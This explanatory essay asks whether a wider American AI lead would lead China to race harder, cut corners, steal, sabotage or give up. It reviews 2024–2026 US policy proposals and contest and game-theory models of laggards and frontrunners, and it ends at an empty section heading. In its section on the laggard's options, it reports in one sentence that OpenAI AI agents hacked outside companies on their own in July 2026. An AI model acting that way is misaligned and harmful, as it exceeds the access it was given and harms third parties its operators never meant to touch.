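# Whether a Wider AI Lead Makes Rivals Race Harder or Give Up

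## The race, the lead and the ways a laggard can respond

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). American companies are ahead, though analysts dispute by how much. Much American policy, from limits on chip exports to proposals for a crash programme, aims to keep or widen that lead. Whether this makes anyone safer depends partly on how China responds as it falls further behind, which Washington does not control. China might slow down because the race looks lost. It might also hurry and skip the tests that catch dangerous faults, or turn to espionage or force.

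A national AGI project is a single, government-led programme that concentrates a country's resources on building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or beats people at all mental work. Its value depends partly on how rivals respond to a wider lead. Suppose such a project widened the American lead by a year. If China slowed down in response, the United States could spend part of that year making its systems safe. If China cut corners to catch up, the extra year would improve safety much less, because the danger would now come from Chinese systems. If China carried on as before, the year's value would depend on how the United States used it.

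### The 2024 proposal and what became of it

The idea reached Congress through the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000 to report every year on how trade with China affects national security. On 19 November 2024 the Commission published 32 recommendations. The trade outlet MeriTalk reported that the first was for Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project was the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bomb.

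The proposal behind the slogan had two measures. Congress would give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give the project a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's top priority for industrial supplies, so that suppliers would have to fill its orders first. This resembles a giant procurement drive more than a secret government laboratory, and neither measure addresses how China would react.

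In 2024, the Commission described the United States and China as "neck and neck" across critical technologies, with the leader varying by field, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. This is an argument for getting ahead, and it is independent of the claim that being far ahead would calm the rival down.

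The language caught on for a while. Gibbons (2026), who thinks nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course, notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The Commission moved on to other priorities. A new federal body for economic statecraft topped its 2025 list, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, and Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) highlighted a programme for quantum technology. The Commission published its next report, with 30 recommendations, on 18 November 2026. The summary in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) covers security reviews for Chinese AI models in sensitive American uses and a requirement that exporters of advanced chips to China certify that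 their sales do not crowd out American needs, but it does not mention an AGI programme.

The White House has meanwhile adopted the aim of staying first, but not the Commission's instrument. In late September 2026 President Trump and the largest AI companies concluded an accord under which each developer agreed, among other obligations, to embed outside evaluators in its laboratories, according to a Townhall opinion column, *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It will coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues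 to lead the World", and it has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Its recommendations are therefore due around the start of February 2027. Clayton has already said, "The risk of not being first is high."

Neither of the nearest things to a common national effort puts the government in charge of building AGI. According to Townhall, several developers have committed $2.4 billion worth of computing power to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to science. Policymakers have also discussed public stakes in private AI firms, but the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) treats these mainly as a way of sharing wealth.

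Some members of Congress want to slow AI development instead. On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, amid wider calls for a pause described in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that their bills would also halt work on systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations until a federal safety review exists, and would allow prison terms of up to 20 years. The bills are stuck in committee, but Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and Sanders intends to revive his bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. As of December 2026, the United States had a declared policy of remaining ahead but no Manhattan Project,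 and private firms were carrying out the policy under voluntary commitments.

### What "AGI" and "the gap" mean

In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. *Two Loops* (2026), a Commission staff paper on China's open AI models, still used that definition in March 2026. The second half of the definition describes what many people call superintelligence. Sanders's bill would prohibit AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions, so on any natural reading it would outlaw what the Commission asked Congress to build in 2024.

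The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that an order of 29 September 2026 replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the executive branch's language. Trump has since said that the Securities and Exchange Commission will make the new term mandatory too, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). A federal document about "SI" may therefore concern a customer-service chatbot, and the term alone is no evidence that its writers have AGI in mind.

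The *frontrunner* in a race is the state, firm or player that is ahead. A *laggard* is behind but has not left the race. The *gap*, or lead, is the distance between them, and people measure it in two ways that don't always change together. A gap in capability is the difference in what the two sides' best systems can do. A gap in months is the time the laggard needs to reach the frontrunner's present level. Suppose both sides gain 10 points a year on some test and the laggard trails by six months, or 5 points. If both sides' progress doubles to 20 points a year and the laggard still trails by six months, the gap in capability grows to 10 points. Someone who worries about a sudden military advantage will care more about the gap in capability, while someone who wants time for safety work will care more about the gap in months.

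A gap in resources is different from both measures. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), relaying a CNBC report, says the Commission judged in 2026 that China remained well behind in available computing power, largely because of American export restrictions. Less computing power tends to produce weaker systems, but a laggard can partly make up for it with better methods or by copying. A laggard also reacts to the gap it believes exists, which may be larger or smaller than the real one.

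### Five ways to respond

A laggard has at least five separate decisions to make, rather than a single choice on a scale from giving up to racing harder.

The laggard's first decision is how much *effort* to put into the race, meaning money, chips, people and political priority. Most people think of effort when they imagine a rival speeding up or dropping out.

*Risk-taking*, or cutting corners, means building or deploying a technology before anyone understands it well, in order to win. It can change independently of effort. A laboratory with a fixed budget can shorten its safety tests, and a laboratory with a growing budget can spend the extra money on longer tests. Frontrunners take risks as well. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, an American company, hacked outside companies on their own, which set off the calls to slow down.

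A laggard can also resort to *theft or copying*. It can use espionage to steal the files that make up a trained model. It can also use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of another developer's model to reproduce some of its abilities without developing them from scratch. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, alleged that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Chinese developers collected the outputs through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts, according to Yeni Şafak's article on the investigation, *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. UA.News reports that Chinese companies have also rented remote access to Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres, which isn't theft but gets around the purpose of the export controls.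 The US Commerce Department has now issued a rule to block this.

*Sabotage or attack* sets the frontrunner back without improving the laggard's own systems. It could be a cyber operation against a data centre or open military action. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, rather than to forestall an imminent strike.

Finally, a laggard can *seek a deal* for a joint slowdown, mutual inspection, or a share in the benefits. A freeze at present levels would preserve the frontrunner's lead, so a laggard may hold out for terms that restrain the frontrunner more than itself.

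A widening gap can push these decisions in opposite directions. If a laggard has little hope of catching up through its own research, each extra billion spent on it buys less chance of winning, so the laggard has a reason to spend less. But it also has a reason to steal more, because the frontrunner's models are now far better than its own and a stolen copy is worth more than before. Someone who tracked only budgets would conclude that the laggard was giving up, while someone who tracked only intrusions would see an escalating race. A state might also increase its effort to gain something it can trade in a deal, or cut its research budget and prepare an attack because it has concluded that holding the frontrunner back is the only course left.

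The House investigators allege copying but also describe state policy and capital behind the Chinese developers, so their account does not show that China has switched from spending to stealing. If the allegations are right, though, a laggard in AI can copy the leader fairly cheaply, and any forecast that considers only effort will miss this.

### What a game-theoretic model can tell us

Much of the argument about rivals and leads relies on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A game-theoretic model describes an invented situation by listing the players, the actions open to each, what each player knows, and a number, called the payoff, for how much each player values each outcome. The modeler then works out what the players would do if each wanted the highest payoff it could get and expected the others to want the same. The usual solution is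 an *equilibrium*, a set of choices, one for each player, where no player could do better by changing only its own.

In this example, two states compete for a prize worth 100 points. Each state can push hard, which takes 20 points off its score, or ease off, which takes off nothing. If the laggard eases off, the frontrunner is certain to win. If the laggard pushes hard, it has some chance of overtaking. The chances below are invented.

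| Laggard's chance of winning if it pushes | Frontrunner pushes | Frontrunner eases off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small gap | 40% | 70% |
| Wide gap | 10% | 15% |

When the gap is small, pushing earns the laggard an average of 40 − 20 = 20 points if the frontrunner pushes and 70 − 20 = 50 if it eases off. Easing off earns the laggard nothing, so it pushes. The frontrunner then earns 60 − 20 = 40 points from pushing and 30 from easing off, so it pushes too, and the equilibrium is a race.

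In this simple model, a laggard facing a wide gap loses points by trying (10 − 20 = −10 in one case and 15 − 20 = −5 in the other), so it eases off. The frontrunner is then sure of the prize, so it eases off too and saves its 20 points.

Even with the same wide gap, the laggard keeps racing if it dreads the frontrunner's victory enough to count it as a loss of 200 points instead of zero. If the frontrunner eases off, giving up is worth −200 to the laggard, while pushing is worth 0.15 × 100 − 0.85 × 200 − 20 = −175. Pushing is also better if the frontrunner pushes, at −190 against −200 for giving up.

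The example shows that two people who expect opposite reactions to the same lead may disagree only about how bad Beijing thinks an American victory would be. It does not predict what China will do. Models are good at locating such disagreements, and they can also expose a conclusion that sounds obvious but does not follow from its premises. Their payoffs, however, have to come from evidence about real governments, and they usually treat a whole country as a single calculating player, though firms, ministries and rulers want different things. Models also cover only the actions included in them. The laggard in the example could only push or ease off, so the result is no evidence about whether a real laggard facing a wide lead would steal, sabotage or negotiate. An equilibrium also need not be desirable, since two states can both cut corners in equilibrium even though each would prefer that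 neither did.

### Four positions

Those who have thought about China's reaction to a wider American lead fall roughly into four camps:

1. A decisive lead would discourage China from racing and give the United States room to slow down when slowing down matters most.
2. A China that is behind but still sees some chance of winning, or whose rulers cannot afford to lose, would take greater risks with the technology in order to catch up.
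3. A growing gap would push China towards stealing the frontrunner's technology, sabotaging its projects or attacking it.
4. China follows its own plans for AI, and the size of the American lead makes little difference to them.

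## The case that a decisive American lead would calm the race

People who hope that a wide American lead would calm the race usually make three claims. The first is that China would see that it cannot win and stop racing. The second is that the United States, with nobody close behind it, would use part of its lead to make its systems safe. The third is that it would then offer China a deal from a position of strength, and China would accept. Some of these claims could prove true without the others. China might give up while American developers keep rushing, or both sides might slow down and still fail to agree on anything.

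### Aschenbrenner's version

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known form in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page monograph he published online in June 2024 (Fortune, 2025). He starts with military power. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he recalls the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. He expects superintelligence to compress decades of military research into a few years, so a lead of one to three years could give an equally lopsided advantage. He thinks it could even let the leader disable a rival's nuclear weapons.

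If that is right, neither side can tolerate being a few months behind, and Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty between close competitors "fanciful". He argues that Cold War arms control worked partly because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building some more would have gained either side little. In a tight AI race, cheating to gain a few months might give one side a decisive advantage.

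He thinks that with a lead of only two months, the United States would have no margin for safety and would race as fast as it could. With a lead of two years, it could "cash in" part of that lead. It might delay for six months during the most dangerous stage, when AI systems are rapidly improving AI, or move much of its computing power to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Once an American victory was certain, Washington would promise not to interfere in its rivals' affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. The rivals would accept safety rules and limits on the technology's spread because "their only option is to come to the table".

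Aschenbrenner does not expect the lead to put China off early. He tells his readers to assume "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort", and he thinks China could build data centres faster than America and steal the algorithms. In his account, the discouragement effect, a weaker contestant's tendency to reduce effort, applies only once the result is beyond doubt. He also fears that China might respond to approaching defeat with a last-ditch military attempt at sabotage, which the deal is partly meant to prevent. He gives little reason, beyond the terms on offer, to expect that Beijing would settle rather than attack when it realised it was losing.

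*Situational Awareness* warns that the lead must also be secure, because China could overtake the United States by stealing a finished model and taking fewer precautions. This risk is much of its case for a government project. Its chapter "IV. The Project" argues that private companies cannot withstand a determined foreign intelligence service, and that competing American laboratories would have to coordinate before they could use any of the lead for safety.

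Aschenbrenner now runs an AI hedge fund. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* compared his forecasts with events up to May 2026 and found that most of the technical ones had come true or were on course. Politics had not gone as he forecast. The laboratories had not merged, the democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition, and Washington had loosened its export controls. Some of his deadlines run to 2027 or 2028, but so far the United States has not tried the strategy he described.

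### Amodei's entente

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a similar strategy, which he called an "entente", in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". A coalition of democracies would gain a clear, perhaps temporary, lead by protecting its chip supply, scaling up quickly and slowing its adversaries' access to chips. It would then use military superiority as the stick and a share in AI's benefits as the carrot. As more countries joined, the holdouts would eventually do better to stop competing and accept the same bargain. Amodei's strategy relies less than Aschenbrenner's on a single dramatic defeat, since the rival would be under pressure from its growing isolation as well as from the gap.

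The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls Amodei's plan fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. A hostile essay in *Current Affairs* objects that Amodei divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. That objection is relevant to the plan's last step, which works only if Beijing believes promises from a coalition formed to defeat it.

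Amodei has sounded more worried since then. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes as a sequel to the 2024 essay. In it, he doubts whether humanity's social and political systems are mature enough for the power they are about to receive, and he makes no exception for democracies. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published in September 2026, he called for outside evaluators inside AI laboratories, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, according to the news agency ANI. These proposals suggest that he does not expect a lead to produce a slowdown by itself, though he could support them and still want the democracies ahead.

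### Speeding up in order to pause

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine a narrower version of the argument in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025). They point out that speeding up American development could, "somewhat paradoxically", reduce racing. Even if China's attitude to the race didn't change, a larger lead would let the United States go more slowly later, around the point where AI passes human level and safety work matters most.

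An American crash programme would allow a longer pause only if China did not speed up as much in response. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States would reach a dangerous level of AI in 24 months and China in 30. America could then pause for six months without being overtaken. If a crash programme cut America's time to 18 months and China still needed 30, the possible pause would double to twelve months. But if China responded with its own crash programme and needed only 24, the possible pause would return to six months, and the world would have six months less to prepare.

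Hadshar and Davidson guess that combining the West's AGI efforts into one project would, on balance, intensify the race between America and China. They expect China to respond by speeding up and putting more effort into stealing models, though a single project would probably be harder to steal from. China might centralise too, and it might try to hold America back, for example by blockading Taiwan. Pooling all the computing power should make the Western project faster, but bureaucracy could slow it down, and having fewer separate teams could mean fewer new ideas.

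They hold this view tentatively and call the piece a rough research note. Their main reason for opposing a single project is the power it would concentrate, not China's reaction. They would reconsider if China lacked the computing power to speed up, or if America centralised unusually efficiently. The Commission judged in 2026 that China remains well behind in computing power, which is some evidence for the first possibility. Their guess is also about centralising, which is a conspicuous political act. A lead that grew quietly through better private research might provoke less of a response, so their pessimism about a Manhattan Project doesn't necessarily apply to other ways of extending the lead.

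### Would the frontrunner slow down?

A lead allows the frontrunner to slow down, but it might use the extra months to get further ahead instead. For example, the American atomic bomb programme continued after Germany was no longer a serious competitor.

Some advocates of a crash programme don't mention slowing down. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, asked the president for several parallel Manhattan-style programmes in its January 2025 memo, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*. Its stated goal was to "secure dominance for the next century". It also asked the National Security Council for options to destroy, disrupt or delay AGI systems that others turn against the United States. The memo doesn't claim that China would give up, or that the lead would allow more time for safety.

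The politics of building a lead also affects how a government can use it. Forethought warns that if Washington centralises in order to beat China, it may find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a bigger lead than it would otherwise have had. A president who had asked Congress for enormous sums to win the race would have to explain why the United States should stop while ahead.

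Private developers also face pressure from each other. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the dangers of its models. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under version 3.0, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This partly supports the calming argument, since a company that talks a great deal about safety has made a lead a condition of stopping. But the competitor may be another American company. If OpenAI is three weeks behind Anthropic, this rule gives Anthropic no room to stop, even if the United States is two years ahead of China. A *national* lead provides time for safety only if someone can get the American companies to slow down together. Aschenbrenner would have the government do this through a single project, and Amodei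 now asks for coordination across the industry, but the size of the lead over China does not determine whether either will happen.

The company also wrote the rule, and it has just shown that it can rewrite it. So the claim that the frontrunner would use its lead for safety is best read as conditional. A lead makes it possible to slow down, which is very hard otherwise, but someone still has to choose to do it.

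### Would the laggard take the deal?

If the United States got far ahead and offered terms, China would have to consider why a country that had already won would keep its promises. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models this problem. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building bombs.

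In the model, two states accumulate AI knowledge one discovery at a time. In each round a state chooses whether to do research, which takes resources and may produce a discovery. Each discovery has a small chance of being "transformative AI", which ends the race. The winner then benefits in every later round, and the loser is harmed. Research sometimes causes accidents, which hurt both states no matter who is responsible. The gap is how many discoveries the laggard is behind.

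Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the frontrunner makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same, but it keeps the final breakthrough for itself. If either side breaks the terms, the pact ends and both do what they would have done without it, which is often to race endlessly.

Whether a decisive American lead would calm the race depends heavily on the everyday value of AI, which is what an ordinary advance is worth to a state even if it never leads to the breakthrough.

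| Everyday value of an AI advance | Gaps at which the two sides can avoid a race |
| --- | --- |
| Low | Every gap above some minimum size; smaller gaps may or may not work |
| Middling | Under some conditions, only gaps within a middle band |
| Very high | None |

The calming argument depends on the top row, which Stafford and Trager call the "Hopeless Laggard" effect. A laggard that is far enough behind may drop out, or the frontrunner may keep sharing no matter how wide the gap becomes, to avoid the accidents that the laggard's research would cause.

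In the middle row, even a distant laggard finds research worthwhile, because ordinary advances bring enough benefit to justify the work. When the gap is very small, the laggard prefers to take its chances in a race, and when it is very large, the frontrunner has so little fear of losing that it stops sharing. In one worked example, the pact holds only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. The laggard breaks it at a gap of one, and the frontrunner breaks it at three or more. Nobody knows how to convert these model units into months. Stafford and Trager show that there is a range of gaps at which the pact holds when discoveries come quickly, any single one is unlikely to be the breakthrough, and the stakes of the final prize are high. High stakes help because they make the frontrunner more afraid of a race. When Stafford and Trager reduced the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 in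 the same example, the pact failed at every gap.

They do not estimate which row describes real AI. AI short of AGI already has large commercial and military uses, and China would want those whoever reached AGI first. This suggests that the lower two rows, where a decisive lead doesn't prevent a race, are closer to reality. But the more damage both governments expect from careless research, the more valuable ordinary advances can be before the Hopeless Laggard effect disappears.

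The timing of the deal is also a problem in the model. Aschenbrenner would wait until American victory was certain, but in the middle row that is too late, because the laggard can no longer punish a broken promise by resuming the race. Paying the laggard money can also fail, because the frontrunner has less reason to pay as the gap grows, and a laggard that foresees this starts racing while it still can. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem by keeping the laggard close enough to resume racing. A frontrunner that wants its promises believed may therefore have to give up the chance to keep widening its lead.

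Aschenbrenner could reply that China wouldn't need to trust anyone, because American military power would leave it no better option than the deal. The model can't test this because its players can't fight or sabotage each other. The reply is coherent, but it makes the deal look much more like a surrender, and a government that expected to face one would have years to look for alternatives.

Stafford and Trager find that the pact can survive imperfect inspection in some cases. It can hold even if the frontrunner cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, particularly when the breakthrough is far off or accidents would do serious damage. If the laggard cannot see the frontrunner's discoveries, a pact with scheduled transfers can still work, but it may collapse through bad luck, because a frontrunner with nothing new to share looks the same as one that is cheating.

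Aschenbrenner and the modellers Stafford and Trager all appeal to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Aschenbrenner presents it as proof that a country in the lead can impose safety rules. Stafford and Trager emphasise that the superpowers added guarantees of civilian nuclear technology only after other countries objected to their draft, and that several of those countries were close to being able to build a bomb. Historians disagree about how far the treaty was a trade of civilian technology for a promise not to build weapons. Either way, it is a weak precedent for a deal with China over AGI, because countries without nuclear weapons agreed to forgo them, while the Soviet Union, America's rival, helped to write the terms and kept its arsenal.

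## Why weaker contestants may stop trying

The hope that a decisive American lead would calm the race depends first on China responding by putting less into it. Economists call this the discouragement effect and study it in contests, where rivals spend resources to win a prize and the losers don't get their spending back. Lawsuits, lobbying campaigns and research races are examples.

The usual explanation, as in the earlier example of a wide gap, is that the weaker side cuts back because extra effort gains it little, which gives the frontrunner room to cut back as well. This pattern doesn't hold in every contest, and much depends on how the frontrunner got ahead.

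### A contest in numbers

The standard simple model is the Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock. Each side's chance of winning is its effort divided by the total effort, as in a raffle where each side buys tickets. A side that puts in three times as much effort as its rival wins 75% of the time. In the examples below, the prize is worth 1 and a unit of effort normally costs 1, so costs are given as fractions of the prize's value.

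Suppose one side puts in an effort of 0.25. If the other side puts in 0.20, it wins 44% of the time and its average gain, net of effort, is 0.244. That gain would be 0.250 if it put in 0.25, and 0.245 if it put in 0.30. So 0.25 is the best reply to 0.25, and since the two sides are alike, both put in that amount in equilibrium.

A contestant's best reply depends on the rival's effort. If the rival puts in r and the contestant puts in e, a little more effort raises the contestant's chance of winning at a rate of r/(r + e)² per unit. Adding effort is worthwhile until that rate falls to 1, where the gain only matches the added effort. This happens at e = √r − r. The best reply is 0.16 against a rival that puts in 0.04, and it peaks at 0.25 against a rival that puts in 0.25. It then falls to 0.16 against 0.64, and to zero against 1. A contestant eases off against a very weak rival because a little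 effort is enough, and against a very strong one because each unit of effort adds little to the chance of winning.

### Three ways to be ahead

There are at least three ways to give one side an advantage in this contest. Strength can reduce the resources that effort requires, so that a side with strength 2 needs half as much per unit. Strength can multiply effort, so that each unit counts double. Or the frontrunner can have a head start, which is past effort that counts towards its chance of winning and requires no further resources.

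| Change from an even contest | Frontrunner's effort | Laggard's effort | Total effort | Laggard's chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Frontrunner's effort costs half as much | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 33% |
| Laggard's effort costs twice as much | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 33% |
| Frontrunner's effort counts double | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 33% |
| Frontrunner has a head start of 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
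| Frontrunner has a head start of 0.64 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 20% |

The effect of a wider lead on total effort depends on whose costs change. Either change in the table makes the frontrunner twice as strong as the laggard, but total effort rises by a third if the frontrunner's costs have fallen and drops by a third if the laggard's have risen. American policy tries to do both, since cheaper computing at home would make American effort less costly and export controls make Chinese effort more costly.

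The laggard's spending changes less than its effort. If each unit of effort cost a laggard twice as much, its spending would fall by 11% and its computing work by 56%. Each side spends 0.22 in all three of the two-to-one contests, because lowering the cost of effort and multiplying its effect are the same change measured in different units. A frontrunner that pays half price for 0.44 units spends 0.22, as does a laggard that pays double for 0.11 units.

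When strength multiplies effort, both sides always put in the same amount, and that amount shrinks as the ratio of their strengths grows. *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, an experimental paper, gives the intuition that the stronger side can keep the same odds with less effort, while the weaker side's effort does less to improve its own odds. But effort declines slowly. The weaker side still puts in 0.16 at four to one, and its effort falls to half its original level only when the stronger side is nearly six times as strong. The weaker side never quits entirely, because driving it out would take more effort than the stronger side finds worthwhile.

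A head start works differently, because a frontrunner with a small one uses it in place of new effort. With a head start of 0.10, the frontrunner puts in only 0.15, so the laggard faces the same total of 0.25 as before and doesn't change its effort. Once the head start, h, reaches 0.25, the frontrunner adds nothing. Beyond that point it has no effort left to cut, so the laggard faces stronger opposition and reduces its own effort to √h − h. The laggard's chance of winning falls to 1 − √h. At a head start of 1 it quits, because even a tiny effort would outweigh the chance of winning it adds.

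So the laggard may respond strongly, weakly or not at all, depending on how the frontrunner got ahead. A lead in AI has elements of all three kinds: cheaper computing, methods that get more from each chip, and a stock of trained models and data. The examples cover effort but not risk-taking, so a frontrunner that reduces its effort in them isn't necessarily spending more time on safety.

### How general is the effect?

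Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, examined the main models of static contests, where each side chooses its effort once without seeing the other's choice. They concluded that the discouragement effect has no robust theoretical foundation in these contests. This challenged the textbook account, which treats contrary results mainly as oddities. They published a journal version in September 2025.

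They sort the models by what happens when two equally strong players both become stronger. If the players' efforts stay the same, the model has "relative types", because only their relative strength matters. In the contest where strength multiplies effort, for example, doubling both players' strength leaves the odds unchanged and each player's effort at 0.25. If the efforts change, the model has "absolute types". When strength lowers costs, for instance, two players of strength 2 each put in 0.50. Contests with head starts also have absolute types.

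In the relative models, a wider gap usually has a clear effect on total effort, but that effect can be an increase or a decrease. One example in the paper uses a tournament in which luck adds a random amount to each side's result, and strength makes a player's own effort count for more and its rival's for less. If the frontrunner is 1.25 times as strong as the laggard, it works 25% harder than in an even contest, while the laggard works 20% less. Total effort rises by 2.5%, provided luck matters enough that the laggard prefers competing to quitting. The only family of commonly used models that Drugov and Ryvkin found to follow the two-step story exactly, with both sides trying less, is the one in which strength multiplies effort.

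In the absolute models, the result depends on how the gap widens. In the contest where strength lowers costs, two contestants with strengths of 1 exert a total effort of 0.50. If the frontrunner gains 0.5 and the laggard loses 0.5, total effort falls to 0.375. If the frontrunner rises to 2 while the laggard stays at 1, it rises to 0.67. If their strengths become 2 and two-thirds, it stays at exactly 0.50. Each of these is a reasonable way to widen a gap, so the claim that inequality discourages effort isn't well defined until someone specifies which change they mean.

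Their criticism is about *total* effort, however, while the argument about China depends mostly on the laggard's effort, which can fall even when the total doesn't. At strengths of 2 and two-thirds, total effort is the same as in the even contest, but the laggard halves its effort, from 0.25 to 0.125, and the frontrunner makes up the difference. Someone who hopes that a lead will discourage China could accept everything in the paper about total effort and still expect China to do less, but they could not assume that the United States would do less too.

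Even the laggard's own effort doesn't always fall. A small head start leaves it unchanged, and in another of the paper's models it rises. In that model, a player's strength measures how far its share of total effort shifts the odds in its favour. If the frontrunner's strength goes from 0.5 to 1 and the laggard's stays at 0.5, both sides raise their effort by half, from 0.125 to about 0.19. The laggard works harder even though its chance of winning drops from 50% to 37.5%, because its effort also reduces the frontrunner's share, which now has a larger effect on the odds.

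When more than two parties compete, their effort also depends on the prizes for places below first. Giebe and Gürtler (2024), in *Player strength and effort in contests*, studied contests among three or more players whose results depend on effort, ability and luck. They found that stronger players work harder than weaker ones when a single winner takes everything, but that weaker players work harder when everyone except the worst performer gets the same prize. This result compares players within one contest, so it doesn't show how anyone would respond to a growing gap. But it suggests that a government that mainly wants to avoid being left behind may behave differently from one that wants to be first.

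Drugov and Ryvkin show that theory alone doesn't establish the discouragement effect, so whether it occurs is an empirical question. They note that the model that produces discouragement may still be the one that best describes reality, and that the effect could also come from psychology that standard models leave out.

### When a small lead ends a race

In a race that lasts for years, a contestant that is behind can see how it is doing and reconsider each month whether to continue. Economists have mostly studied such races using patents, where the first firm to make an invention gets the reward and the others get little or nothing.

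In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) asked when a small lead is enough to make a rival quit. In their first model, a firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment grows with the time it has spent on research. The patent is valuable enough to justify one firm's research, but if two firms raced to the end, both would expect to lose money. If one firm starts even slightly earlier, the other drops out immediately, even though it could have got lucky and made the discovery first.

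The argument works backwards from a later stage of the race. As the firms gain experience, each eventually reaches a point where continuing is profitable even if its rival never quits. The frontrunner reaches that point first, and from then on nothing can drive it out. The laggard would still lose money by continuing, so it would quit. Both firms know this from the start, so the frontrunner has no reason to quit earlier, and the laggard has no reason to spend money on a race it will later abandon.

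This result depends on the market being too small for both firms to expect a profit from racing to the end. Otherwise, neither would quit. The result therefore applies poorly to China if China finds ordinary advances worth the work, as the distant laggard does in the middle row of Stafford and Trager's table.

The laggard also quits in this model because it can never gain more experience than the frontrunner. Fudenberg and colleagues' second model allows leapfrogging, where the laggard becomes the favourite. Firms must make a preliminary discovery before they can work on the final one. A less experienced firm may get lucky and make the preliminary discovery first, which can force the former frontrunner out. Depending on the costs and odds, the laggard may quit at once, stay for a limited time, or keep going until the other firm pulls too far ahead. The hope of becoming the favourite keeps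 it in, and a fair chance of winning from behind isn't enough if it can never take the lead.

In their third model, research progress doesn't depend on luck, but each firm learns what the other has been doing only after a delay. In each period, a firm can stop, cruise to gain one unit of knowledge, or hurry to gain two at more than twice the cost. If a firm is two or more units behind, it quits and the leader cruises to the finish.

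With a gap of one unit, neither side can safely be predictable. Suppose the prize is worth 10, cruising costs 0.8 and hurrying costs 2, and the frontrunner needs one more unit while the laggard needs two. If the frontrunner were sure to cruise, the laggard would hurry and have an even chance at the prize. If the frontrunner were sure to hurry, the laggard would quit, and the frontrunner would have hurried needlessly. In equilibrium, the frontrunner cruises 40% of the time and the laggard quits 76% of the time.

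A bigger prize doesn't make a laggard that is two units behind start trying again. Hurrying could at best bring it within one unit, where its expected payoff is still zero because a frontrunner defending a bigger prize hurries more often. High stakes keep a laggard trying only if its effort gives it a real chance of winning, as in the opening example of a state that dreaded its rival's victory.

In this model, a close laggard stays in the race because the firms learn about each other's progress with a delay. If they learn twice as fast, the gap that the laggard will tolerate halves, and as the delay shrinks to nothing, any gap makes it quit. So a laggard that can hide its progress has more reason to continue than one whose rival can watch it closely. Fudenberg and colleagues think that continuing from behind would be worthwhile if the research were uncertain enough and the delay long enough.

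### Effort at different points in a race

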